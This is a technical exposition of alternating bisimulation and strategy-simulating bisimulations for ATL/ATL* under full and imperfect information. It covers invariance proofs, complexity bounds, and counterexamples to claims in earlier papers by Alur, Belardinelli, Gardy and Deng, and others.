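These are the clauses of power bisimulation, applied to single rounds instead of whole games. The replies of the other agents run in the opposite direction from A's choices. If β is to serve A as well as α does, β must not allow any outcome that α rules out, so each reply to β needs a counterpart among the replies to α. In the bisimulation game a round therefore has four steps:

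1. Spoiler picks a model, say M, and chooses actions there for A.
2. Duplicator chooses actions for A in N.
3. Spoiler chooses the actions of all other agents in N, which settles the next state there.
4. Duplicator chooses the actions of all other agents in M and must reach a state with the same atoms.

(If a joint action has several possible results, whoever completes the round also picks the result.)

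The clauses never compare the names of actions. The bisimulation with labelled arrows required an a-arrow to match an a-arrow, but here a joint action of A can match one with a different name. Demangeon, Dima and Varacca (2023) explain in *Observational Preorders for Alternating Transition Systems* that labels in process theory determine which processes can synchronise and what an observer sees, whereas in a game they only group the arrows that remain possible after a choice.

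A relation that matches arrows by name is an alternating bisimulation for every coalition. If s Z t, action zig and zag ensure that the same joint actions are available at both states, so A can play β = α at t. If a joint action that includes α leads from t to t′, then by action zag, an arrow with the same label leads from s to a state that Z relates to t′. This proves coalition zig, and coalition zag follows in the same way.

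### An action that agent 1 does not need

In the following game, agent 1 plays a or b while agent 2 plays x or y. The game then stays in the state it has reached. The atoms w and l are true at the states of the same name.

| | Agent 2 plays x | Agent 2 plays y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | w | w |
| Agent 1 plays b | w | l |

Agent 1 can force w by playing a. If agent 1 plays b, agent 2 decides between w and l. In a smaller game, agent 1 can only play a, which leads to w′, where w is true. Let s and t be the starting states of the larger and the smaller game, and let Z link s to t and w to w′. Z does not link l to any state.

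Z is an alternating bisimulation for {1}. The only nontrivial case is coalition zig for b. In the smaller game, agent 1 matches b with a, which can lead only to w′, and Z relates w′ to one of the two states possible after b. So b adds nothing to what agent 1 can guarantee, and the clauses do not require a copy of it in the smaller game.

Yet ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X l is true at s, where the agents can play b and y together, and false at t. Neither agent can guarantee l alone. Z is also an alternating bisimulation for agent 2, because y leaves both w and l possible and any action in the smaller game matches it. The two games therefore agree on what each agent can guarantee alone but differ on what the agents can guarantee together.

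### Carrying a strategy through an infinite play

The conditions for an alternating bisimulation concern single rounds, but ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ concerns whole plays. Let Z be an alternating bisimulation for A with s Z t, and let σ be a joint strategy for A in M. Then A has a joint strategy τ in N such that, for every play from t that follows τ, some play from s follows σ and Z links the two plays state by state.

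As in the proof about finite game trees, the members of A follow τ by keeping an imaginary play going from s alongside the real one. In each round:

1. They find the joint action α that σ prescribes after the imaginary play so far.
2. Z links the current states of the two plays, so coalition zig supplies a β, which they play in N.
3. The other agents act, and the real play moves to some t′.
4. By coalition zig, t′ has a partner that α leaves possible in M. The imaginary play moves there, and Z links the current states again.

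If more than one choice of β or of the partner would work, the members agree in advance which to use. The imaginary play then depends only on the real history, which they all see, so τ is a well-defined joint strategy. (Agents with partial information may be unable to work out the imaginary play, which is why their uniform strategies need a different kind of matching.) The imaginary play follows σ in every round, and each new round extends it without changing earlier ones. An infinite real play therefore produces an infinite imaginary play that follows σ.

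The invariance theorem now follows for A-formulas, the ATL* formulas in which A is the only coalition. An induction on formulas proves two claims together: linked states satisfy the same state formulas, and plays that match state by state satisfy the same path formulas. The cases for X and U hold because two matching plays still match after the same number of states is removed from the front of each. Suppose σ makes ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ true at s, and let τ be the strategy constructed from σ. Every play from t that follows τ matches a play that follows σ, and ψ is true of the latter. By the induction hypothesis, ψ is also true of the play from t, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at t. The proof from t to s uses coalition zag.

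With coalition zig alone, Z is an alternating simulation, which preserves A-formulas from M to N as long as negation applies only to atoms. Alur and his co-authors wanted this one-way version in 1998 so they could check that a system component meets its specification without restricting what its environment may do.

#### Strategies without memory

The 1998 paper wrongly adds that strategies that depend only on the current state can be transferred in the same way. Suppose that an agent can switch back and forth between two states where p is false, and can leave either of them for a state where p stays true. A smaller model has only one state where p is false, and the agent can stay there or leave. The models are bisimilar, but an agent without memory can make p first become true at the second step only in the larger one, by switching at one state and leaving at the other. In the smaller model,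 it has to do the same thing every time it is in the state where p is false.

This makes no difference to ATL formulas, because in ATL memoryless strategies are as good as strategies with memory. Ågotnes and his co-authors prove invariance for ATL directly with memoryless strategies, by assigning each reachable state of N a fixed partner in M and copying the action that σ prescribes there. This works for "always". They leave "until" to the reader as similar, but in that case the partner must be chosen more carefully. In the example, if the assigned partner is the state where the agent switches, an agent following the copied strategy stays put forever and never reaches p. The proof works if the assigned partner is one of the suitable partners from which σ guarantees the goal soonest, because each step then brings the goal closer.

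### The converse

On finite models, states that satisfy the same A-formulas are bisimilar for A. The proof is the same as for power bisimulation, except that it uses the outcomes of one round instead of final outcomes. If a joint action α of A at s has no match at t, we can construct a formula φ that is true at every state in out(s, α) but that no joint action of A at t can guarantee. Then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ is true at s and false at t.

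The separating formulas need only one temporal operator, X. So if two states of finite models differ on any A-formula of ATL*, they also differ on a formula built from atoms, ¬, ∧ and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X. With "until" and "always", one can express more properties but cannot distinguish more states.

Alur and colleagues (1998) state a stronger form of the theorem, in which models that are bisimilar for A also agree on formulas about the coalition of all remaining agents. This form fails for the two-coin game and a game in which agent 2 alone decides whether p is true next. Agent 1 cannot force either outcome in either game, so the starting states are bisimilar for {1}. But ⟨⟨2⟩⟩Xp is false in the coin game and true in the other.

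The stronger form does hold for turn-based games in which every joint action has one result. In these games, the remaining agents can guarantee ψ exactly when A cannot guarantee ¬ψ, so every formula about what they can guarantee is equivalent to one about what A can guarantee.

### Covering every coalition

To preserve the truth of all ATL* formulas, one relation has to satisfy the clauses for every coalition. Ågotnes and colleagues require this in their definition of a full bisimulation. Checking only the largest coalition is not enough. The starting states of the coin game and agent 2's game are bisimilar for {1,2}, because the two agents together can bring about either outcome in both games, but they are not bisimilar for {2}. Checking each agent separately is not enough either, as the game with the extra action b shows.

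Even a separate bisimulation for each coalition is not enough, because formulas can mix coalitions. This takes four positions, each with one round left to play:

| Position | When p becomes true | Who can force p alone |
|---|---|---|
| either | each agent plays yes or no, and at least one plays yes | agent 1, and also agent 2 |
| neither | both show a coin, and the coins match | nobody |
| only 1 | agent 1 plays yes, or shows a coin that matches agent 2's | agent 1 |
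| only 2 | agent 2 plays yes, or shows a coin that matches agent 1's | agent 2 |

Agent 1 begins by moving to "either" or "neither" in model M, and to "only 1" or "only 2" in model N. No agent can force p to be false at any of these states.

A bisimulation for {1} pairs "either" with "only 1" and "neither" with "only 2", since it matters only whether agent 1 can force p. A bisimulation for {2} pairs them the other way round. For the coalition of both agents, and for the empty coalition, one can link all positions of M to all positions of N. The starting states are thus bisimilar for each of the four coalitions taken separately. But

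⟨⟨1⟩⟩X(⟨⟨1⟩⟩Xp ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩Xp)

is true at the start of M and false at the start of N, because only "either" allows each agent to force p.

The empty coalition must also be checked. It has no choices, so its clauses require every possible next state on each side to have a partner on the other. This is ordinary bisimulation without labels, and it ensures that matched states agree on formulas such as ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Xw, "w is true next whatever anyone does", which is true in the smaller game without action b and false in the larger one. If every joint action has exactly one result, the condition for the coalition of all agents is the same as for the empty one, so two agents require three checks.

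### The cost of checking

The 1998 paper gives an algorithm for simulation that extends directly to bisimulation. It starts with all pairs of states that agree on atoms and repeatedly deletes every pair that violates a clause with respect to the remaining pairs. If the models have n and n′ states, this takes at most n·n′ rounds, each of which tests at most n·n′ pairs. Testing one pair takes time polynomial in the number of joint actions that A has at the two states. The surviving pairs form the largest alternating bisimulation for A. The problem is PTIME-complete, meaning that it is solvable in polynomial time and at least as hard as every other problem that is.

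The bound assumes a model that lists all joint actions, and ten agents with two actions each already have 1,024 of them at a single state. Checking every coalition also takes time polynomial in the size of such a model. At a given pair of states, agents who have only one action at both do not affect the clauses. If k agents have more than one action at one or both of the states, at most 2ᵏ coalitions need checking, and 2ᵏ is no larger than the number of joint actions at one state times the number at the other.

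Comparing whole strategies directly takes much more computation than comparing moves round by round. Alternating trace containment requires that for every strategy of A in M, there is a strategy of A in N that allows only sequences of atoms the first also allows. It corresponds to formulas ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ whose goal ψ contains no further ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Alternating simulation, the round-by-round relation, is stronger, since it guarantees trace containment by the transfer of strategies. Deciding trace containment is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on all inputs.

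### Randomised moves

An agent in the coin game does better by tossing the coin than by choosing a side, because a toss makes p true with probability one half whatever the other agent does. *Game Refinement Relations and Metrics* (de Alfaro, Majumdar and colleagues, 2008) studies two-player games in which players may randomise and formulas take values between 0 and 1, such as the highest probability with which a player can guarantee a goal.

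The 2008 paper shows that, when moves are simultaneous, matching randomised actions one by one can separate states at which all formulas have the same value. This approach requires that for every randomised action at one state, the other state has an action with the same probabilities of reaching each class of equivalent states. Some of the same researchers had earlier worked along these lines. The approach fails because a player may need different randomised actions for different goals, with no single action that serves both.

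The corrected definition first fixes a goal, which assigns each state a number between 0 and 1 and gives linked states the same number. For every such goal, the highest average that player 1 can guarantee for the next state's number must be the same at any two linked states. De Alfaro and colleagues call the largest relation that meets this condition and respects the atoms "game bisimulation".

Unlike alternating bisimulation, this relation is the same whichever player one starts from, because of von Neumann's minimax theorem. The theorem implies that the most player 1 can guarantee on average for an assignment k is one minus the most player 2 can guarantee for 1 − k. The relation distinguishes the coin game from the game in which agent 2 decides alone, even though the two are bisimilar for {1}, because agent 1 can guarantee p with probability one half in the coin game but cannot guarantee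 any positive probability of p in the other.

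## Hidden information: translating whole strategies

When agents cannot see everything, alternating bisimulation no longer preserves what they can achieve, even with knowledge clauses added. In the game G, for example, player A secretly plays a or b, and then player E plays c or d. Playing a leads to state u, where only c wins, and playing b leads to state v, where only d wins. The easy game has the same moves, but c wins and d loses whatever A plays. Its states are written with a prime.

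The relation that links each state of G to the state of the same name in the easy game satisfies the clauses of an alternating bisimulation for {E}, because E can force a win and can force a loss at each of u, v, u′ and v′. Winning takes d at v and c at v′, but the clauses don't require the action names to match. The relation also satisfies the knowledge clauses, because E cannot tell u from v or u′ from v′. Yet E has a uniform winning strategy in the easy game, "always c", and none in G.

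The match fails because it handles one state at a time. It pairs c at u′ with c at u, and c at v′ with d at v, so it turns "always c" into "c at u, d at v". E cannot carry this out, because a uniform strategy must make the same choice at u and v. Belardinelli and colleagues show the same failure with two one-agent models that match step by step in time and knowledge but differ on whether the agent can reach p.

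Matching arrows by name would distinguish G from the easy game, since c leads from v to lose and from v′ to win′. But it would also distinguish games that differ only in their action names, and it still would not preserve the abilities of agents without memory, as a pair of models later in this section shows. Belardinelli and colleagues (2022) instead compare strategies on whole groups of states.

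### Objective and subjective ability

Strategies in this section are uniform and memoryless, so an agent's action depends only on the current state. For such strategies, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ has two readings at a state s:

- Objective: A has a uniform joint strategy σ such that ψ is true of every play that starts at s and follows σ.
- Subjective: A has a uniform joint strategy σ such that ψ is true of every play that follows σ and starts at a state that some member of A cannot tell from s.

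(No agent can tell s from itself, so the subjective reading covers plays from s whenever A has a member. The empty coalition has none, so no play counts and every formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ comes out true. That case needs a rule of its own.)

In the toy election, suppose the voter has chosen candidate 1 and sent no signal. The official can make candidate 1 win in the objective sense, by publishing the result, but not in the subjective sense, because for all the official knows, candidate 2 is ahead. At the start of the election, the voter alone cannot get anyone elected in either sense, since the official may suppress the result. In both senses, the voter can keep either candidate out by voting for the other, and the two agents together can get either candidate elected.

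Under the subjective reading, every member of A knows that the strategy works, but need not know that the others know it. Belardinelli and colleagues (2020) also consider a reading that requires common knowledge that the strategy works.

The subjective reading can express knowledge. Under it, K_i φ is equivalent to

⟨⟨i⟩⟩(φ U φ).

The formula φ U φ is true of a play exactly when φ is true at the play's first state. It requires φ at some point n and at every point before it. These points always include the first state, and when n = 0 they include no other. So the choice of strategy makes no difference, and ⟨⟨i⟩⟩(φ U φ) is true at s if and only if φ is true at every state that i cannot tell from s. For a larger coalition, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U φ) is true exactly when every member of A knows φ.

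Under the objective reading, no formula can express that an agent knows p. Suppose two models have the same single agent, who has only one action, and the same two states s and t, with p true only at s. Play that starts in either state stays there. The agent can't tell s from t in the first model but can in the second. Every objective formula has the same truth value at s in both models, because the only play from s stays at s. But the agent knows p at s only in the second model.

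### Common knowledge neighbourhoods

A single agent must make the same choice at every state in one cell. For a coalition, the constraints can also link states that no member confuses. In the noisy game J, A cannot tell "click" from "quiet", and E cannot tell "quiet" from v, but no player confuses "click" with v. If both players had choices at these states, A would have to act the same way at "click" and "quiet", and E the same way at "quiet" and v. A decision about "click" could therefore affect what is possible at v.

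The common knowledge neighbourhood of a state s for coalition A, written C(s), is the set of states reachable from s by chains of ~ᵢ links with i in A. In J, the neighbourhood of "click" for both players is {click, quiet, v}. For one agent, C(s) is the agent's cell. A fact is common knowledge in A at s exactly when it is true at every state in C(s).

No member's indistinguishability link leads out of a neighbourhood, so coalition A can choose its actions inside one neighbourhood without restricting its choices elsewhere. A uniform strategy for A therefore amounts to a separate choice for each neighbourhood. Belardinelli and colleagues call a uniform strategy that covers only some states a partial strategy.

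### The definition

Let M and N have the same agents and atoms, though perhaps different actions. For a strategy σ, let out(s, σ) be the set of states that can come next if the members of A act at s as σ prescribes. A relation Z between the states of M and N is a simulation for A from M to N if it satisfies four clauses:

- atoms: if s Z t, the same atoms are true at s and t;
- knowledge: if s Z t and t ~ᵢ t′ for some i in A, then s ~ᵢ s′ for some s′ with s′ Z t′;
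- strategies: there is a strategy simulator ST for Z, as described below;
- neighbourhoods: if s₁ Z t and s₂ Z t, then C(s₁) = C(s₂).

A strategy simulator has one function for each pair of neighbourhoods C in M and D in N where Z links some state of C to some state of D. The function maps each uniform partial strategy σ on C to a uniform partial strategy ST(σ) on D. For all x in C and y in D with x Z y, every state in out(y, ST(σ)) must have a Z-partner in out(x, σ).

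Z is a bisimulation for A if Z is a simulation from M to N and its reverse is a simulation from N to M.

The condition on ST is the coalition zig clause with one change. In an alternating bisimulation, A may answer the same action differently at different linked pairs, but here one translated strategy has to work for all the linked pairs in the two neighbourhoods. This rules out the relation between G and the easy game. "Always c" wins at both u′ and v′, so its translation would have to win at both u and v, but neither "always c" nor "always d" wins at both.

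Under the neighbourhoods clause, a bisimulation can merge two states only if they lie in the same neighbourhood, which limits how far it can shrink a model. If the members of A see everything, each neighbourhood is a single state, so Z has to be one-to-one. This is stricter than necessary for ATL, because alternating bisimulation already preserves ATL formulas for memoryless agents with full information. In ATL*, though, a memoryless agent can lose abilities when states are merged, as the earlier example of an agent switching between two states showed.

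### Nine states and six

Belardinelli and colleagues apply the definition to the toy election from the official's point of view. The full model has nine states: the start, one state for each vote, four states for the combinations of vote and signal, and two states where a candidate has won. The official cannot tell apart the two states after the vote, or the four states after the signalling stage. If the official suppresses the result, the state does not change.

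The smaller model drops the signal. The voter does nothing in the first step and votes in the second. The two models are related as follows.

| States of the full model | State of the small model | Official's options | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | start′ | wait | the second stage |
| voted 1; voted 2 | idle′ | wait | "1 ahead" or "2 ahead", as the voter decides |
| voted 1, no signal; voted 2, signal | "1 ahead"′ | publish or suppress | candidate 1 wins, or no change |
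| voted 2, no signal; voted 1, signal | "2 ahead"′ | publish or suppress | candidate 2 wins, or no change |
| candidate 1 has won | won 1′ | wait | no change |
| candidate 2 has won | won 2′ | wait | no change |

For the coalition consisting of the official alone, each neighbourhood is one of the official's cells. The clauses then hold for these reasons:

- Atoms. They are true only at the last two rows, where linked states agree.
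- Knowledge. The official cannot tell "1 ahead"′ from "2 ahead"′, and each of the four corresponding states in the full model lies in a cell with states of both kinds. The two states after the vote form one cell and correspond to idle′.
- Strategies. The simulator copies the official's action. Publishing leads to a win for the same candidate in both models, and suppressing changes nothing in either. At "voted 1" and at "voted 2", the voter can still bring about either lead by choosing whether to signal, and at idle′ the voter can do so by voting.
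- Neighbourhoods. Where two states share a partner, the official cannot tell them apart. In the other direction, no state of the full model has more than one partner.

The official therefore has the same abilities in both models, under both readings. The relation is not a bisimulation for the voter, who can distinguish the two states after the vote, but the voter also has the same abilities in both models.

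Belardinelli and colleagues also propose a model with five states, in which the voter votes at the same moment as the official publishes, and leave it to the reader to find a bisimulation for the official between this model and the six-state one. None exists. Let O be the official, and let win₁ and win₂ be the atoms for the two results. Under the objective reading,

⟨⟨O⟩⟩X⟨⟨O⟩⟩X(⟨⟨O⟩⟩F win₁ ∨ ⟨⟨O⟩⟩F win₂)

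is true at the start of the six-state model. After two steps one candidate is ahead, and publishing makes that candidate win. In the five-state model the formula is false, because after two steps the voter can still choose either candidate as the official publishes. Under the subjective reading, the two models do agree on every formula about the official's abilities, since the official does not know who is ahead.

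### Carrying a strategy from one model to the other

The invariance theorem states that if Z is a bisimulation for A and s Z t, then s and t satisfy the same A-formulas of ATL*, under either reading of ability. As with full information, most of the proof consists of transferring strategies from one model to the other. Suppose that Z is a simulation for A from M to N, that s Z t, and that σ is a uniform strategy for A in M. We need a uniform strategy τ for A in N such that, for every play from t that follows τ, some play from s follows σ and Z links the two plays state by state.

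When agents have memory and see everything, they can work out τ during play by keeping an imaginary play in M going alongside the real one. Memoryless agents cannot do this, so τ has to fix an action for every state in advance. Belardinelli and colleagues construct it one neighbourhood at a time:

1. On C(t), let τ be the translation of σ from C(s).
2. Take any state y that play can reach next under τ. The knowledge and strategies clauses ensure that y has a partner x. If τ does not yet cover C(y), let it be the translation of σ from C(x) there.
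3. Repeat step 2 for the states that play can reach from the newly covered neighbourhoods.

Step 2 does not depend on which partner of y we choose or on the state at which play enters C(y). All partners of y lie in the same neighbourhood, by the neighbourhoods clause. Now suppose that play can also enter at y₂, which has a partner x₂. A chain of indistinguishability links leads from y to y₂, so by the knowledge clause a matching chain leads from x to some partner of y₂. By the neighbourhoods clause, this partner lies in C(x₂). So C(x) = C(x₂), and each neighbourhood of N receives its strategy from exactly one neighbourhood of M.

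This also makes τ uniform. If a member i of A cannot tell y from y₂, both states lie in the same neighbourhood, where τ comes from a single application of the simulator. Simulators produce only uniform strategies, so i acts the same way in both states.

No stage changes what an earlier stage fixed, so the union of all stages is again a uniform strategy. On an infinite model the construction may never finish, but the union still covers every state that play can reach, because play reaches each one after finitely many steps. In neighbourhoods that play cannot reach, each member may choose any available action, as long as it is the same throughout each of the member's cells.

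Under the objective reading, the real play starts at t and the matching play at s. Whenever Z links the current states x and y, τ on C(y) is the translation of σ on C(x), so every state that τ allows next has a partner that σ allows next. Repeating this step extends the matching play forever. Under the subjective reading, the real play may start at a state t′ that some member i cannot tell from t. The knowledge clause gives a partner s′ that i cannot tell from s, and the matching play starts there.

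The induction on formulas then proceeds as for alternating bisimulation, and the reverse simulation gives the direction from t to s. The theorem also holds if K_i is added to the language for every i in A, under either reading, because the knowledge clause and its reverse are the ordinary zigzag clauses for ~ᵢ. It does not cover the knowledge or abilities of agents outside A.

### A missing bit of memory

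*Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities with an Application to ThreeBallot* (Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues, 2017) gave an earlier version of the definition, without the neighbourhoods clause. That paper's preservation theorem is false, and the 2022 paper gives a counterexample with one agent and two models.

In the first model, play moves from the start to L or R, and the agent cannot tell which. At L, action b reaches the goal, where p is true, and action a has no effect. At R, the roles of a and b are reversed. The second model is the same except that L and R each have two versions, and the action that does not reach the goal switches between them. The agent can tell version 1 from version 2 but still cannot tell L from R.

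| Model | State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to | States the agent cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| merged | L | L | goal | R |
| merged | R | goal | R | L |
| split | L1 | L2 | goal | R1 |
| split | R1 | goal | R2 | L1 |
| split | L2 | L1 | goal | R2 |
| split | R2 | goal | R1 | L2 |

In the merged model, a memoryless agent must play the same action every time. "Always a" gets stuck at L and "always b" gets stuck at R, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Fp is false at the start. An agent with one bit of memory would succeed by playing a first and then b. In the split model the agent needs no memory, because it can tell from the version whether it has already tried a. It plays a in version 1 and b in version 2, which reaches the goal from L1 through L2 and from R1 directly, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Fp is true at the start.

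One relation links L to L1 and L2, R to R1 and R2, start to start, and goal to goal. It satisfies every clause except the one about neighbourhoods, which fails because L is linked to states in two different cells. The relation also matches arrows by name and the agent's indistinguishability links, so it is an ordinary bisimulation, and the two starting states satisfy the same formulas built from ⟨a⟩ and K_i.

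The 2017 proof fails at the translation step. Defining τ on the cell {L, R} requires choosing one cell of the split model to translate from, and the proof does this by ranking the states in an arbitrary order. Suppose the chosen cell is {L1, R1}, where the agent plays a. Then τ is "always a". When the real play stays at L, the matching play moves from L1 to L2, where the original strategy prescribes b. From then on, τ differs from the original strategy at the matching play's current state, although the proof assumes that they agree.

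The extra bit makes a difference to an ATL formula such as ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Fp only with partial information. For agents who remember everything, the 2020 paper by Belardinelli and colleagues defines simulators on histories of play.

Gardy and Deng, in *Simulations for Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information*, started from the 2017 definition and relaxed a different clause, the requirement that every indistinguishability link in one model have a counterpart in the other, which they consider too restrictive. Their simulation keeps a record, called the tracker, of the situations that a member of the coalition could confuse, and requires the translated actions to be consistent only in those situations. They note that under the subjective reading, some matching of knowledge may still be necessary because the formulas can express knowledge.

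The models above show that Gardy and Deng's method can fail for agents without memory, contrary to their statement that it works for agents with or without memory. The tracker compares only situations that arise after the same number of steps, and after any given number of steps the split model can be in only one of its two versions (or at the goal). The tracker therefore never compares L1 with L2, and copying the agent's actions passes all the tests.

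### The cost of checking

The neighbourhoods clause makes bisimulations harder to find. Ordinary and alternating bisimulations are closed under union, so an algorithm can start with all pairs of states and delete those that violate a clause. With the neighbourhoods clause, bisimulations are not closed under union. Take a model made of two unconnected copies of the same game. Linking every state to itself is a bisimulation, and so is linking every state to its copy. Their union links each state to states in two different neighbourhoods, so it is not a bisimulation, and no largest bisimulation exists. An algorithm may therefore have to search among relations.

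Belardinelli and colleagues show that deciding whether two states are bisimilar for a given coalition is NP-hard and lies in Σ₅ᴾ, the fifth level of the polynomial hierarchy. The first level is NP, the class of problems where every yes-answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Each further level adds one alternation between "there is" and "for every" before that check.

We can check a simulator's translations one at a time, because the neighbourhoods clause gives each neighbourhood only one counterpart. This avoids using the whole simulator as a certificate, which could be too large because it lists a translation for every partial strategy, and there can be exponentially many. Two states are bisimilar if a relation Z links them and satisfies the other clauses, such that for every partial strategy on a neighbourhood, the linked neighbourhood has a matching partial strategy,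 and vice versa.

The problem belongs to Σ₃ᴾ, the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Belardinelli and colleagues place it at the fifth level because they count two further alternations in the definition of "matches", which requires a partner for every next state. But these quantifiers range only over states of the two models, which a computer can go through one by one in polynomial time, so they don't raise the level. Belardinelli and colleagues suspect that their bound is exact, but leave the question open. If the problem were as hard as every problem at the fifth level, the whole hierarchy would collapse to the third, which most complexity theorists do not expect. There is still a gap between the lower bound, NP-hardness, and the upper bound, Σ₃ᴾ.

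The proof of NP-hardness translates a propositional formula, such as (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y), into a game with one state for every occurrence of a literal (a variable or its negation). Three agents act together. Agent 1 sees only which clause the state belongs to and picks one of that clause's literals. Agent 2 sees only which variable the state contains and gives it a truth value. Agent 3 sees nothing and has nothing to do. Play fails exactly when agent 1 picks the state's own literal and agent 2's value makes that literal false. A uniform strategy thus picks one literal for each clause and one value for each variable, and it succeeds from every state exactly when the values make all the chosen literals true. A strategy that succeeds from every state therefore exists if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

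A second game adds an action "skip" that always leads to success. The two games are meant to be bisimilar for the three agents exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The printed proof gives the new action to agent 1, which does not work because agent 1 can tell clauses apart. Agent 1 can therefore skip in one clause and not in another, which creates strategies that may have no counterpart in the first game. For the satisfiable formula x ∧ x, the first game has two states, and every uniform strategy either succeeds from both or fails from both. In the second game, agent 1 can skip only in the first clause while agent 2 makes x false, so play succeeds from one state and fails from the other.

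Giving "skip" to agent 3 fixes the proof. Agent 3 cannot tell any of these states apart, so it must skip in all of them or in none. If the formula is satisfiable, a bisimulation links each state to the state with the same name in the other game, translates "skip" into a strategy that always succeeds, and leaves all other strategies unchanged. If the formula is not satisfiable, the agents can guarantee success only in the second game, so by the invariance theorem there is no bisimulation.

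Checking a formula directly may take less computation than searching for a bisimulation. According to *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023), checking an ATL formula in a model with partial information and memoryless strategies is in Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems, which lies inside the second level of the hierarchy. (The same task is undecidable for agents who remember everything.) A reduction therefore helps mainly when a person proposes the smaller model and the relation, as Belardinelli and colleagues do for the ThreeBallot voting protocol, and then verifies the clauses by hand.

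For a coalition of one agent, the simulator can translate a strategy by copying the agent's action from each cell to the linked cell. This works if Z matches atoms, arrows by name and the agent's indistinguishability links, and satisfies the neighbourhoods clause, all in both directions. The copy is uniform because each cell has only one counterpart, and the arrows supply the matching next states. One can check these conditions pair by pair, without listing any strategies. With several agents, copying can fail, because two states that an agent cannot tell apart in one model may have partners that the agent can tell apart in the other.

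## Does agreement on every formula imply a bisimulation?

On finite models where the agents see everything, states that satisfy the same formulas are bisimilar, because every failed match yields a formula that separates them. This result fails when agents have hidden information and must use uniform strategies. In the paper that introduced the neighbourhoods clause, Belardinelli and colleagues give pairs of models that agree on every formula about a coalition's abilities but have no bisimulation for that coalition, for both the subjective and the objective reading of ability.

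### Four states in a chain

Two agents act once, at the same time. Agent 1 plays a, b or c, and agent 2 plays x, y or z. The game then moves to a state "won", where p is true, or to a state "lost", and stays there. It can start in any of four states. It has a lenient and a strict version, which differ only in which pairs of actions win.

| State | Agent 1 cannot tell it from | Agent 2 cannot tell it from | Winning pairs, lenient game | Winning pairs, strict game |
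|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | none | (a, x), (b, y) | (a, x) |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | (a, x), (b, y) | (a, x), (b, y) |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | (a, x), (b, y) | (a, x), (b, y) |
| 4 | 3 | none | (a, x), (b, y) | (b, y) |

Under the subjective reading, all eight starting states satisfy the same formulas about what the two agents can do together. A strategy only has to work at the actual state and at the states that one of the agents confuses with it. In the strict game, always playing (a, x) is therefore enough to win at states 1 and 2, and always playing (b, y) is enough at states 3 and 4. The agents can also guarantee a loss by playing (c, z). Since winning and losing plays are the only two kinds, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ψ is true at a starting state exactly when ψ is true of at least one kind. The claim follows by induction on formulas.

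A bisimulation would have to translate the lenient strategy "always (a, x)" into a strict strategy that wins at all four states, because the neighbourhood of each state contains all four. No uniform strategy wins at all four. To win at state 1, agent 1 must play a and agent 2 must play x. Agent 1 cannot tell 1 from 2, so it also plays a at 2, where agent 2 must then play x. Agent 2 cannot tell 2 from 3, so it also plays x at 3, where agent 1 must then play a. Agent 1 cannot tell 3 from 4, so it also plays a at 4, where a loses.

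The formulas do not capture whether one joint strategy wins at all four states. Subjective ability requires a strategy to win only from the states one link away, while uniformity constrains the strategy's choices along the whole chain. Objective ability requires it to win only from the actual state, so the same two games also refute the converse under that reading, as Belardinelli and colleagues noted in 2020.

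### Left or right

A single agent is enough for the objective reading. The agent plays L or R and cannot tell state l from state r. At l, L wins and R loses, while at r, R wins and L loses. A second model has only one starting state, l′, where L wins and R loses.

From each of l, r and l′, the agent has one winning strategy and one losing strategy, so the three states satisfy the same objective formulas, by the same induction as before. But no bisimulation can link l to l′. It would also have to link r to l′, since the agent confuses r with l and l′ is alone in its cell. The translation of L would then have to win at l′, because L wins at l, and lose there, because L loses at r.

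The models differ in whether the agent knows which action wins, and the formulas don't express this. Adding the operator K₁ doesn't help. K₁⟨⟨1⟩⟩Xp is true at both l and l′, because some action wins at l and some action wins at r. The agent knows at both states that some action wins (*de dicto*), but knows which one (*de re*) only at l′. The subjective reading separates the models, since it makes ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Xp true at l′ and false at l.

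Another possible explanation is that the definition of bisimulation requires more than objective formulas can express. Gardy and Deng's looser simulation links l to l′ in both directions under the objective reading, because it does not require a partner for r.

### Pre-bisimulation

Belardinelli and colleagues also looked for a matching condition that agreement on subjective formulas does guarantee, which they call pre-bisimulation. It keeps the clauses for atoms and knowledge but drops the neighbourhoods clause. Its strategy simulator translates strategies on a smaller set E(s), the states that at least one member of the coalition cannot tell from s.

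The lenient and strict games are pre-bisimilar if we link each state to the one with the same number. For example, E(2) is {1, 2, 3}. If a uniform strategy in one game produces a combination of wins and losses at these three states, some uniform strategy in the other game produces the same combination.

Pre-bisimilar states can still disagree on formulas. Belardinelli and colleagues show this with a counterexample that uses an opening step, which also works here. Suppose we add four opening states to each game, one leading to each of the states 1 to 4. Neither agent has anything to do in the opening states, and agent 1 cannot tell them apart. Linking each state to its counterpart in the other game still gives a pre-bisimulation. But a subjective strategy now has to succeed from all four opening states, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩Fp is true at those states in the lenient game and false in the strict one.

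Belardinelli and colleagues also claim the converse, that states which agree on all subjective formulas are always pre-bisimilar. Two games with a single agent, who can only wait, show that this is false:

- In one game, a coin already lies under a cup, and the agent cannot see it. At the next step the cup is lifted, and p is true if the coin shows heads.
- In the other, the coin has not been tossed yet. The toss happens in the next step, in full view, and p is true if the coin lands heads.

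In both games, the agent must allow for both results, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ψ is true at the start exactly when ψ is true of both kinds of play. The games therefore agree on every subjective formula, even though the result is already settled in only one of them. But "heads under the cup" leads only to a state where p is true, while the state before the toss can also lead to one where p is false, so no pre-bisimulation links the two states.

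The proof fails because pre-bisimulation compares results state by state, whereas the truth of a subjective formula depends on the results from all of E(s) together. Agreement between s and t does imply a weaker condition: for every uniform strategy σ on E(s), there is a uniform strategy τ on E(t) such that each result of τ satisfies the same formulas as some result of σ, though the two results may come from states that are not partners. Pre-bisimulations also match results in this looser way, so the games with the opening step show that such matching does not guarantee agreement either.

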